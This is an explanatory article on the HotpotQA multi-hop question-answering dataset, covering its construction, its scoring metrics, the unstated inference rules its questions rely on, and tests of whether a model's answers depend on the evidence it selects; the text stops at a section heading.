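# Multi-hop question answering on HotpotQA and how to tell whether a model chains facts

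## How HotpotQA's questions were made

HotpotQA is a collection of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia, each with a short answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, the Montreal institute Mila and Google released it in 2018 for training and testing programs that answer questions. They designed most questions to require facts from two articles. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun.

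Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, print the two paragraphs behind this question and number their sentences. The first paragraph opens the article on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun (sentence 1). The album came out after the band had split up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died (sentence 2). Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam released it on his own label (sentence 3). The second paragraph opens the article on Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band formed in 1987 (sentence 4) and active until 1990 (sentence 5). Andrew Wood was its frontman (sentence 6). He died days before the band's debut album, "Apple", was due out (sentence 7), and it was released some months later (sentence 8).

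The intended route has two steps. A reader starts from "Apple", finds that the dead member is Andrew Wood, and then looks for the band Wood sang in earlier. Each step is a *hop*: one step of finding or inferring a fact that a later step, or the answer, depends on. A *multi-hop question* is one meant to be answered by combining two or more such facts from different places. Wood is the *bridge entity*, the person, place or thing that links the first fact to the second, and the question does not name him. The person who wrote the question also marked the sentences needed for the answer, in this case 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. These are the *supporting facts*. (Sentence 4 does little more than explain what Mother Love Bone is, so the marking is a matter of judgement.)

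Someone who had read only the paragraph on *Return to Olympus* could answer "Malfunkshun" with some confidence, because sentences 1 and 2 describe a band whose singer later joined Mother Love Bone and died. They would not need to know when "Apple" was due. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show whether a model used one paragraph or both.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a "hop". In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note that some count a move between documents and others a move between sections of one long document, and that a step of common-sense reasoning can count too. Their definition requires a set of supporting texts $P_q = \{p_1, \dots, p_k\}$, with $k > 1$, that together entail the answer to the question $q$. The condition $k > 1$ is meant to exclude questions that one hop can solve, but such questions can still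 meet the definition, because if one paragraph entails the answer, so does that paragraph together with any other. A stricter definition would also require that no single text entail the answer by itself.

### How models answer, and how the answers are scored

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to compute how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely word and adding it to the text. To train the model, developers run it on examples and adjust the numbers slightly each time so that the wanted output becomes more probable.

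Most early systems trained on HotpotQA were smaller networks that picked out a stretch of the given text instead of writing an answer. *F1 is Not Enough!* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes one such system, which is trained to reduce the sum of four errors: one for the type of answer (yes, no or a stretch of text), one for the answer's first word, one for its last word, and one for which sentences are relevant. Reducing this sum moves the model's outputs towards the annotated answer and the sentences marked as relevant. The sum doesn't require the answer to come from the sentences the model selects, and Schuff and colleagues found outputs where it did not. More recent models usually receive the question and paragraphs as ordinary text. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, for example, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of January 2025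 on HotpotQA without giving them any worked examples.

Two scores for the answer are standard, and HotpotQA took both from SQuAD, an earlier collection by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*. *Exact match* (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Before comparing, the scoring script, HotpotQA's *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, puts both answers in lower case and strips out punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the formula in its simplest form:

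$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot |\text{pred} \cap \text{gold}|}{|\text{pred}| + |\text{gold}|}$$

Here $|\text{pred}|$ is the number of words in the model's answer, $|\text{gold}|$ is the number in the reference, and $|\text{pred} \cap \text{gold}|$ is the number they share. This equals the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer).

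Vendrow and colleagues give a HotpotQA question that shows how exact match (EM) and F1 differ. It asks which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French, and the reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". A model that answers "Salma Hayek" is correct but gets an EM of 0. Its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. In samples from HotpotQA and two other reading collections, Vendrow and colleagues found faults in up to 30% of the questions, largely because the questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. On yes/no questions, the scoring script gives an F1 of 0 to anything but the right word.

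HotpotQA also scores the supporting facts by comparing the sentences a model selects with those the question's author marked. A joint score multiplies answer precision by supporting-fact precision, does the same with recall, and computes F1 from the two products. Suppose a model correctly answers "Malfunkshun" but selects only sentences 1 and 2 of the five marked. Its precision on the sentences is 1 and its recall is 2/5, so its joint F1 is about 0.57. The joint score therefore penalises incomplete evidence, but a model can select all five sentences and still have taken its answer from the first two.

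### Choosing pairs of paragraphs

SQuAD could not have tested whether a model chains facts. Rajpurkar and colleagues had workers write up to five questions about one paragraph at a time, and only 13.6% of the 192 questions they examined required combining several sentences.

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, a dataset that spreads the evidence for an answer over several articles. In a typical query, the model must identify the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai from one article that places the gardens in Mumbai and another that places Mumbai in India. A program generated the queries from a database of facts, so they cover only the properties in that database. Each query consists of an item, a property and a blank, which the model fills from a list of candidate answers. WikiHop also has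 no sentences marked as evidence, so researchers cannot compare the text a model relied on with the text it should have used.

Yang and colleagues wanted questions in people's own words, about pairs of articles, with the evidence marked. In pilot studies, they gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets were unsuitable for writing a sensible multi-hop question, so they decided to choose the pairs themselves.

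HotpotQA's questions are based on the introductory paragraphs of articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 October 2017. The dataset's download page defines an article's introductory paragraph as the first one with more than 50 characters. The links in these paragraphs were used to build a directed graph, a network of one-way connections, with an edge $(a, b)$ wherever the introductory paragraph of article *a* links to article *b*. A link usually means that the text states some relation between the two subjects, and Wikipedia's editors have already settled which "Andrew Wood" or "Apple" it refers to.

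The linked article *b* supplies the bridge. In the HotpotQA paper's example, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. However, the bridge is not always the linked article. In the Mother Love Bone example, only the paragraph on *Return to Olympus* mentions the other paragraph's subject, so the hyperlink must lead from the album to Mother Love Bone. But the question names Mother Love Bone and leaves out Andrew Wood, who appears in both paragraphs.

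Some linked pages make poor bridges. Huge numbers of articles link to countries but have little else in common, and few workers could write a sensible question about something as technical as the IPv4 internet protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled pairs from each of 591 categories in lists of popular Wikipedia pages, checked by hand whether the pairs allowed a multi-hop question, and kept the categories where they usually did. To produce a pair for a worker, the collection program randomly drew a page from the kept categories and then a link to that page, so a page with thousands of incoming links was no more likely to come up than a page with five.

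Questions written from pairs of linked Wikipedia articles are *bridge questions*. The other type, *comparison questions*, didn't require linked articles. For these, Yang and colleagues curated 42 lists of similar things from Wikipedia, such as the highest mountains on Earth. The program drew two entries from the same list, choosing longer lists more often. A worker given Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant might ask which of them played for more NBA teams. The program offered workers a linked pair 75% of the time and a comparison pair 25%.

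For half of the comparison pairs, workers had to write a question with a yes or no answer. This rule was meant to prevent questions that could be answered from only one of the two articles. For example, a reader with only the Iron Maiden article can answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but needs both bands' articles to answer whether they are from the same country. The other half of the comparison questions had no safeguard against being answerable from one article.

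### The people who wrote the questions

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the questions. Each worker saw two paragraphs, called the question's *gold paragraphs*, in a chat-like interface that could give hints. The worker then wrote a question meant to require both paragraphs, gave the answer and marked the supporting facts. Workers had to use the complete names of people and things so that the question would make sense to someone who had not seen the paragraphs.

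Workers could earn two kinds of bonus on top of their pay. One went to those who had written the most questions each time another 200 came in, and the other depended on how many questions a worker wrote per hour. Yang and colleagues hoped the bonuses would bring in better data more efficiently, but both rewarded quantity, and a question that needs two paragraphs presumably takes longer to write than one that only seems to. Their published procedure also doesn't include having a second worker try each question with one of the paragraphs missing, a check that Mavi and colleagues list among the practices makers of multi-hop datasets have since adopted.

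### What "easy", "medium" and "hard" mean

Some workers had written questions that needed only one paragraph, and the researchers tried to separate these out. They read roughly three to ten questions by each of the most prolific workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, all of that worker's questions went into the easy set. Because the "easy" label depends on who wrote the question, the easy set must contain some genuine multi-hop questions. One-paragraph questions by less prolific workers, whose questions were not sampled, could stay in the other sets.

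Yang and colleagues built a question-answering network, based on the best designs of the time, to sort the remaining 94,690 questions by difficulty. They ran a three-fold cross-validation, in which they split the questions into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated until they had tested every part. The network answered 60% of the questions correctly and with high confidence, and these became the medium set. The rest became the hard questions, which the team split at random into one training set and three evaluation sets.

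| Set | Questions | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18,089 | mostly single-hop | training |
| Medium | 56,814 | multi-hop, answered by the 2018 model | training |
| Hard | 15,661 | multi-hop, not answered by the 2018 model | training |
| Development | 7,405 | hard | evaluation, answers public |
| Test, distractor | 7,405 | hard | evaluation, answers withheld |
| Test, full-wiki | 7,405 | hard | evaluation, answers withheld |

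(The training file in circulation is slightly smaller than the three training sets in the table. Hugging Face's *hotpot qa* page lists 90,447 questions, where the table adds up to 90,564.)

"Hard" means that a 2018 model did not confidently give the right answer, not that the question has more hops. Yang and colleagues checked by hand and judged 93.3% of the medium questions and 92.0% of the hard questions in the development set to be multi-hop. The two sets differed more in the kinds of questions they contained. Questions that ask for the one entity with several stated properties made up 32% of the medium set but only 15% of the development set, so the 2018 model evidently found them easier. Selecting questions by model failure also means that a question with a wrong reference answer will usually count as hard, because a model that reads correctly will not match that answer.

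### The distractor and full-wiki settings

HotpotQA tests models on the same kind of question in two settings. In the *distractor setting*, a model receives ten shuffled paragraphs, of which two are the gold paragraphs and eight are *distractors* from other Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues picked the distractors automatically, using the question as a search query. Their search method, bigram tf-idf, ranks paragraphs by the words and pairs of neighbouring words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare ones. The distractors therefore tend to share wording with the question. A bridge question usually doesn't name the bridge entity, so nothing in the query steers the search towards paragraphs that resemble the second hop.

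In the *full-wiki setting*, the model has to find evidence among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, of which there are more than five million. This hurts performance far more on bridge questions than on comparison questions, which usually name both of the articles the model needs. The two settings have separate test sets because a distractor context contains the gold paragraphs, so it would reveal part of what a full-wiki model is supposed to find.

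The distractor and full-wiki settings overlap in practice. The full-wiki development file has the same questions as the distractor file, each with the ten paragraphs that the HotpotQA team's search system ranked highest. In the instructions for its baseline code, the team warns that the gold paragraphs may or may not be among the ten and encourages others to substitute their own search results. A wrong answer on that file can mean that the model failed to combine two facts or that it was never given one of them. The distractor setting is therefore better controlled for judging whether a model chains facts. Because only the development set has public answers and supporting facts, it is the natural place to test the effect of removing, replacing or adding paragraphs.

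### What kinds of reasoning the questions call for

Yang and colleagues drew 100 questions from the development and test sets and sorted them by the reasoning they seemed to require.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bridge entity, then ask about it | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? (Buddy Hield, then his team, the Sacramento Kings) |
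| Compare two entities | 27% | Do the bands LostAlone and Guster have equally many members? (yes) |
| Find the entity that has several properties | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirates player had the nickname "The Cobra"? (Dave Parker) |
| Infer a property through a bridge entity | 6% | In which city is a certain Marine Corps unit? (its air station, then the station's city, Havelock) |
| Other, with more than two supporting facts | 2% | Which other towns joined the ward that gave the retailer Yodobashi Camera its name? |
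| Single-hop | 6% | one of the two paragraphs is enough |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

These are the authors' judgements on a small sample. With 100 questions, the true share of the largest group could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than 42%, and the single-hop share could be between about 3% and 12%. In a second sample, taken from the medium and hard training questions, 38% were bridge entity, 29% several properties and 20% comparison. A model trained on HotpotQA is therefore tested on a somewhat different mix of questions from the one it was trained on.

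The kinds of reasoning also differ in how much chaining they involve. In the Buddy Hield question, a reader must identify the player before looking up the team. In the question about LostAlone and Guster, the reader can count the members of the two bands in either order, since neither count helps to find the other. The question about "The Cobra" sets two conditions on the same man, and a reader who finds the nickname in one paragraph may never check the other condition. Only the two bridge-entity types, 48% of the sample, clearly require one fact in order to look for the next. Even a model that reasoned as HotpotQA's designers intended would therefore chain facts, in this strict sense, on only about half of the questions. The 6% figure for single-hop questions is also too low, since later studies, which Mavi and colleagues review, found that a single paragraph is enough to answer many more.

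## The inference rules the sentences leave unstated

To draw an answer from two facts, a reader sometimes needs an *inference rule*, a general statement that licenses a conclusion from facts, such as "what is based in a place is located where that place is". Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, contrast HotpotQA with RuleTaker, their collection of puzzles that include every rule a system needs. HotpotQA's rules are implicit, so a system has to learn from examples which chains of facts are valid. The rule they mention is that "causes" is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The contrast fits some kinds of HotpotQA question much better than others.

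### A puzzle that states its rules

A RuleTaker puzzle consists of some facts, some rules and a statement to label true or false. In one example, the facts about a man called Bob are that he is big and that he is round. There are four rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Rule 1:}\quad & \text{big}(x) \rightarrow \text{rough}(x)\\
\text{Rule 2:}\quad & \text{young}(x) \wedge \text{round}(x) \rightarrow \text{kind}(x)\\
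\text{Rule 3:}\quad & \text{round}(x) \wedge \text{big}(x) \rightarrow \text{blue}(x)\\
\text{Rule 4:}\quad & \text{rough}(x) \rightarrow \text{green}(x)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ stands for any person, $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The puzzle gives the rules in English, so rule 1 reads "Big people are rough."

The statement "Bob is green" follows from two rules. Bob is big, so he is rough by rule 1, and because he is rough, he is green by rule 4. No sentence in the puzzle describes Bob as rough, so a system has to derive that fact instead of looking it up.

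"Bob is kind" is false. Only rule 2 can establish that someone is kind, and it applies only to someone both young and round. Nothing in the puzzle makes Bob young, and RuleTaker uses a *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

Clark and colleagues generated the facts and rules at random, and no combination of them appears in both the training and the test puzzles, so remembering that Bob was green in an earlier puzzle doesn't help. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on puzzles that needed up to a certain number of steps and tested it on longer ones. After training on up to three steps, it labelled 98.8% of four-step statements and 97.6% of five-step statements correctly. After training on at most one step, it labelled only 36.8% of two-step statements and 12.3% of five-step statements correctly, below the 50% expected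 from guessing.

Scores that far below chance suggest that the model makes a consistent mistake. The test pairs statements that follow from the rules with negated ones that don't. A model that cannot derive "Bob is green" will presumably label it false, label "Bob is not green" true, and be wrong both times. The model evidently learned to chain rules from three-step examples but not from one-step examples. Clark and colleagues leave open whether the model is "reasoning" and conclude only that it reliably gives the answers a formal reasoner would.

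### The question types in logical form

Nobody can run the same experiment on HotpotQA, because its annotations mark which sentences matter but not how to combine them. But Yang and colleagues give an example of each reasoning type, and writing these out in logic shows what a reader has to add.

The question about the most valuable player (MVP) of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, asks for the $z$ in

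$$\text{MVP}(\text{2015 Diamond Head Classic},\, y) \wedge \text{plays for}(y, z)$$

One paragraph gives Buddy Hield as $y$, and the other gives the Sacramento Kings as $z$. Database programmers call this operation a *join*, which matches entries in two tables on a value they share. The formula has no arrow because the question states both relations and the order in which to use them. A reader who has both facts needs no inference rule, because the second fact contains the answer.

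Most HotpotQA questions that combine two relations mention both. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *QASC*, examined 50 such questions from the development set and found that 47 did.

The question about "The Cobra" places two conditions on the answer itself:

$$\text{former member}(z, \text{Pittsburgh Pirates}) \wedge \text{nickname}(z, \text{"The Cobra"})$$

This is an intersection. A reader could list all the former Pirates and everyone with that nickname, then look for someone on both lists. The question again states both conditions, but the evidence has a small gap. The quoted sentence includes Dave Parker among "current and former members" of the team without specifying which he is, while the other paragraph describes him as a former player in Major League Baseball. A reader has to add that someone who no longer plays in the league cannot be on one of its teams.

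The question about the towns that joined Yodobashi Camera's namesake ward needs more facts but no new kind of step:

$$\text{named after}(\text{Yodobashi Camera},\, y) \wedge \text{merged into}(z, y) \wedge z \neq \text{Yodobashi}$$

Comparison questions are different, because often no sentence contains the answer. The question about the bands LostAlone and Guster, for example, requires counting:

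$$|\{x : \text{member}(x, \text{LostAlone})\}| = |\{x : \text{member}(x, \text{Guster})\}|$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The paragraphs name three people for each band, so the answer is yes. But the three people in Guster's paragraph are its founding members, so answering "yes" requires assuming that nobody joined later. This is a closed-world assumption, and it is not stated in HotpotQA.

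A question about which of two people is older needs a rule as well:

$$\text{born}(a, s) \wedge \text{born}(b, t) \wedge s < t \rightarrow \text{older}(a, b)$$

The rule is obvious to people, but a biography gives only the dates. A model that applied the rule backwards could read both dates correctly and still get every such question wrong.

### The Marine unit at Cherry Point

HotpotQA's example of inferring a property through a bridge entity is "What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in?" One paragraph places a unit at Marine Corps Air Station Cherry Point, and the other places the air station in Havelock, North Carolina. The question mentions neither the air station nor the relation "based at". A reader has to think of looking for a base and then apply a rule:

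$$\text{based at}(x, y) \wedge \text{located in}(y, z) \rightarrow \text{located in}(x, z)$$

Here the reader receives only the relation to the right of the arrow and must find two others that lead to it, whereas the Hield question gives both relations and the reader fills in the names. The rule is reasonable but has exceptions, because military units can be sent elsewhere. The group sent its headquarters to Iraq in 2005, so "located" has to mean "has its home base".

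Even with this rule, the printed evidence doesn't support the answer. The quoted paragraph is about Marine Tactical Air Command Squadron 28, whereas the question is about Marine Air Control Group 28. These are different units. The squadron belonged to the group and commanded other units within it. To get from the squadron's base to the group's, a reader needs to know that the squadron is part of the group, and also needs a second rule:

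$$\text{part of}(s, g) \wedge \text{based at}(s, y) \rightarrow \text{based at}(g, y)$$

This rule does not always hold. Marine Air Control Group 48 is headquartered at Naval Station Great Lakes in Illinois, but its Squadron 24 is headquartered in Virginia Beach, Virginia. Applying the rule to Squadron 24 would wrongly place the group's headquarters in Virginia.

For Group 28, the conclusion happens to be true. The 2d Marine Aircraft Wing's *Marine Air Control Group 28*, the group's official page, lists its location as Cherry Point. (The Marines deactivated the squadron in 2022.) A system with a paragraph placing the group itself at Cherry Point would need only the rule about bases and cities.

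Yang and colleagues report that the supporting facts match the printed text exactly for every example in their table, and they take this as a sign of good annotation. Here it means that the marked facts, as printed, don't connect the squadron to the group. A model could answer "Havelock" and get full marks either by assuming that groups share a base with their squadrons or by mistaking one unit for the other because both names contain "Marine", "Air" and "28".

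### Names, pronouns and the word "the"

Other unstated steps are so small that readers rarely notice them. A join works only if $y$ is the same thing in both facts, but the two paragraphs may name it differently. The basketball player Buddy Hield appears in the other paragraph as Chavano Rainier "Buddy" Hield, and Dave Parker appears elsewhere as David Gene Parker. The reader assumes that each pair of names refers to one man. A reader can also mistake two things for one because they share a name, since "Yodobashi" can refer to a town, a ward or a shop.

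Pronouns and shortened descriptions also need resolving. In the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, the second sentence begins with "It", meaning the album, and goes on to "the band", meaning Malfunkshun. It then mentions "lead singer Andrew Wood" without repeating whose lead singer he was. *R4C* (2019), a dataset that asks systems to justify their answers to HotpotQA questions, makes steps like this explicit. Each step is a triple consisting of two noun phrases and a relation between them, and the relation can use words that are not in the articles, such as "is lead singer of". The missing step here would be:

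$$\langle \text{Andrew Wood},\ \text{is lead singer of},\ \text{Malfunkshun} \rangle$$

A reader must still know that a band's lead singer is one of its members, and must infer from "later of Mother Love Bone" that Malfunkshun was Wood's earlier band.

The word "the" introduces another assumption. The question refers to "the member of Mother Love Bone" who died just before "Apple" came out, which presupposes that exactly one member did:

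$$\exists!\, y\; \big(\text{member}(y, \text{Mother Love Bone}) \wedge \text{died just before}(y, \text{"Apple"})\big)$$

The symbol $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one". The paragraph reports Wood's death, but it doesn't rule out another member's death. "The former band" likewise presupposes that Wood had only one. If he had sung in two earlier bands, the question would have two correct answers and the scoring script would accept only one. "Just before" is also loose, because the album appeared months after Wood's death.

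A model that fails at any of these steps can give the same wrong answer as one that fails to find the second paragraph. The steps also make hops hard to count. If a common-sense step counts as a hop, the Cherry Point question has at least three hops, although it comes with only two paragraphs.

### Linked facts that support no conclusion

HotpotQA's bridge questions come from pairs of linked articles, but a link doesn't guarantee that two facts support a conclusion. WikiHop, which was also built by following links between articles, has an example. The article on the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai mentions their sunset views over the Arabian Sea, and the article on the Arabian Sea names Pakistan among the countries on its shores. The path from the gardens through the sea to Pakistan is as well connected as the path through Mumbai to India, but overlooking a sea that borders Pakistan doesn't mean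 the gardens are in Pakistan.

Welbl and colleagues checked how often the path to the *correct* answer supported it. They showed three workers a fact from their database and the articles along the path, and asked whether the fact followed from the texts. The workers reached no majority on 9.5% of the samples. Among the rest, the verdict was "follows" for 59.8%, "likely" for 14.2% and "does not follow" for 25.9%. So the texts did not support about a quarter of these facts, even though the database listed them as true and the articles were linked.

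The workers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone always agrees, was 0.253. The task is hard partly because people supply rules without noticing. One WikiHop sample gives Poland as the footballer Witold Cichy's country of citizenship. The intended path runs from his article to the article on his birthplace, a town in southern Poland. But his own article describes him as Polish, so a reader who knows what "Polish" means doesn't need the second article. The intended path is arguably weaker, since people are not always citizens of the country they were born in.

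A much larger check used QASC, Khot and colleagues' set of multiple-choice science questions. In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) built eQASC by collecting up to ten possible two-sentence explanations for the correct answer to each question. A program searched 17 million sentences using the question and answer as the query. For each of the top 20 results, it looked for second sentences that shared a word with that result and contained a word from the question or answer that the result lacked. This produced 98,780 pairs. Three workers judged each pair, and 25,947 (26.3%) were judged valid chains.

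One question asks what eats krill and plankton, and the answer is sponges. A valid chain links the fact that sponges are filter feeders to the fact that filter feeders eat krill and plankton. An invalid chain links the fact that whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, to the fact that sponges contain microscopic animals. Both chains share many words with the question and answer, but only the valid one supports the answer.

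The 26% figure is roughly the share of pairs in which most workers thought that both sentences were needed and that together they were enough. It excludes some pairs that do support the answer, because some of the "no" verdicts were for pairs in which one sentence justified the answer by itself. Jhamtani and Clark also counted a pair as invalid whenever the workers reached no majority.

Jhamtani and Clark also replaced repeated nouns with letters to expose the pattern behind each chain. One pattern was "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y". The workers accepted a chain with this pattern which said that cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in cell nuclei. They rejected one which said that smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, so particulates are in ozone. Both chains are invalid, since two things in the same container need not be inside each other.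 The workers probably accepted the chain about proteins because they knew its conclusion was true. People who check a model's reasoning by reading it may likewise judge whether the conclusion is true instead of whether the chain is valid.

The links between sentences in HotpotQA can also be weak. In *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019) treated two sentences as connected if they named the same entity or were in the same paragraph, then searched for paths from each question to its answer. The selected paths contained the answer for 93.6% of the development questions. When they chose the shortest path, its sentences had an F1 of only 58.5% against the marked supporting facts.

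Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about a government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The better chain includes a sentence stating that Shirley Temple played the role. Another includes the fact that Temple starred in the film's sequel, from which a reader might guess that she was also in the original. Chen and colleagues accept both chains but call the second less justified. It depends on the rule that actors keep their parts in sequels, but studios often recast them.

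### Why QASC leaves the middle out

QASC's designers wanted questions that don't reveal their own structure. One question is "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" The answer is electricity production, because uneven heating of air produces wind and people use wind to produce electricity. Khot and colleagues write the general form of such a question roughly like this:

$$r_1(x, y) \wedge r_2(y, z) \rightarrow r_3(x, z)$$

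A solver receives only $x$, the heating of air, and $r_3$, "harnessed for". It must work out the intermediate entity, wind, and both relations on the left, "produces" and "used for". The Hield question instead provides $r_1$ and $r_2$ and has no $r_3$.

To get such questions, Khot and colleagues gave each worker one science fact and let them choose a second from a large collection. The worker then combined the two into a new statement and based a question on it. Automatic checks required both the statement and the question to leave out at least one intermediate entity that linked the two facts. Without these checks, workers might have written questions that spell out both steps, such as "What can something produced by differential heating of air be used for?", which a system can simply split into two look-ups.

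Leaving out wind makes the facts harder to find. An ordinary search with the words of the question and answer put both intended facts among its top ten results for only 2.9% of questions. A two-step search, which used new words from the first fact to look for the second, did so for 44.4%.

It also makes the facts harder to combine, since different pairs of relations can lead to the same kind of conclusion. For example, transplanted organs can trigger an immune response because their cells carry antigens, which trigger such responses. This chain combines a location with a cause. Carbon dioxide in groundwater can form caverns because it creates carbonic acid, which dissolves limestone. This chain combines two causes. Khot and colleagues analysed 50 QASC questions and set aside 7 that needed only one fact and 4 that used neither of the intended facts. Only 2 of the other 39 mentioned both relations.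 They found 25 rules for combining relations.

Jhamtani and Clark argue that questions with a visible structure, such as one about the nationality of James Miller's wife, are easier and less natural. They are probably right that such questions are easier. Their claim that the questions are less natural is doubtful, since people do ask about the nationality of someone's wife, and Jhamtani and Clark offer no count of the questions people ask.

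### Does HotpotQA contain rules?

The paragraphs in HotpotQA describe particular people, places and works, but don't state the general rules that the answers depend on. HotpotQA contains rules, if at all, only in the sense that some of its answers are correct because a rule holds.

The questions about Hield and Parker are not good examples even of that. Answering them takes matching names, combining conditions, and everyday knowledge such as what "former player" means. The question supplies the relations, so there is no rule to discover like the transitivity of "causes", which is much more typical of QASC. Inferences through a bridge entity and most comparisons do depend on unstated rules, and these two types made up about a third of Yang and colleagues' evaluation sample.

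It is less clear that a system could learn the rules from HotpotQA itself. Only 2 of the 100 medium and hard training questions that Yang and colleagues sampled involved inferring a property through a bridge entity. At that rate, the two sets would contain about 1,450 such questions out of 72,475, and those would have to cover the rule about bases and cities along with every other rule of this kind. Clark and colleagues were also describing systems that trained on the dataset. A current language model that answers HotpotQA questions without worked examples must have learned the rules in its general training.

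The type of question therefore limits what a tester can learn from an answer. A model that fails on the Hield question did not find, read or match the facts correctly, because the question requires no special rule. A model that misjudges which of two people is older may have found both birth dates but applied the wrong rule. A tester can tell these failures apart by asking for the two dates separately.

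## Scoring an answer and finding what made it hard

HotpotQA's scoring script computes exact match (EM) and F1 three times for each question: for the answer, for the sentences that a model selects as evidence, and for the two together. The evidence EM is 1 if the model selected all the supporting facts and nothing else. The joint F1 that Yang and colleagues use combines the precision and recall of the answer's words, $P_a$ and $R_a$, with those of the selected sentences, $P_s$ and $R_s$:

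$$\text{Joint } F1 = \frac{2\, P_a P_s R_a R_s}{P_a P_s + R_a R_s}$$

Suppose a question has three supporting facts. A model gives the exact reference answer and selects four sentences, including two of the three. Its answer precision and recall are both 1, its evidence precision is 2/4 and its evidence recall is 2/3, so

$$\text{Joint } F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

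A model that answers "Malfunkshun" but selects only two of the five marked sentences gets the same score, although it left out most of the evidence and the first model included extra sentences. Both have a joint EM of 0, because joint EM requires the answer and the evidence to match exactly.

Joint F1 equals the F1 of the evidence when the answer is exact, and it is 0 when the answer shares no words with the reference, however good the evidence is. A high average therefore requires correct answers and correct evidence sentences on the same questions, but a model can achieve it without using those sentences to reach the answers.

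Correct answers and correct evidence can be only loosely connected, as they were for the baseline network that Yang and colleagues trained on HotpotQA in 2018. On the 7,405 development questions in the distractor setting, it gave the exact answer to 44.4%, selected exactly the right sentences for 22.0%, and did both for 11.6%. So its evidence was exactly right for 26% of the questions it answered exactly and for 19% of the others. EM is strict, since one extra sentence is enough to fail it, but a network that worked out its answers from the sentences it selected should show a wider gap.

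### Does the answer depend on the evidence?

In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff and colleagues read the outputs of two HotpotQA systems and found two faults. Some answers came from sentences that the system had not selected, and some selected sentences were unrelated to the answer. One output with both faults still had a joint F1 of 0.5. Its answer was correct, but the system had selected only one of the two sentences needed, and not the one containing the answer. Joint F1 can also be too harsh. A system that gives a wrong answer and selects the sentence that led to it scores 0, although that sentence would help a user spot the mistake.

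Schuff and colleagues propose two scores that need no reference answers. For the fact-removal score, FARM, they delete up to $k$ of the sentences that the system selected, starting with those it rated most relevant, and run it again. They then do the same with sentences it did not select. If $c_{\text{rel}}$ and $c_{\text{irr}}$ are the shares of answers that change in each case, then

$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}$$

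The answer-location score, LocA, depends on where the answer appears. With $A$ answers in total, of which $I$ lie inside the selected sentences and $O$ lie in other sentences,

$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

The comparison covered four systems on the development set in the distractor setting. One was the network from *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019). The "select and forget" variant erases every sentence it has not selected, then looks for an answer. The "coupled" variant is trained with an extra penalty for answers and evidence that do not go together.

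| System | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select and forget | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Coupled | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Both changes | 49.0 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

The system with the best joint F1 has the worst FARM and LocA scores. When Schuff and colleagues deleted up to four of the sentences it had selected, 23% of its answers stayed the same. These answers did not depend on the evidence the system offered, though some may have stayed the same because another sentence repeated the information or because the system guessed "yes" or "no".

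Schuff and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge whether answers to 25 questions were correct. Each person saw either one system's answers and evidence or the human annotations. The share of correct judgements was 10.8% higher with the coupled system than with Qi and colleagues' network, and 9.2% higher with the select and forget system. Joint F1 puts the three systems in exactly the reverse order. With only three systems, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six, so the study is better evidence that joint F1 can mislead than that FARM and LocA are reliable.

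Neither new score tests for chaining. A system that reads one sentence, answers from it and selects only that sentence would have a perfect LocA, and its answers would usually change if that sentence were removed.

### Changing what the model reads

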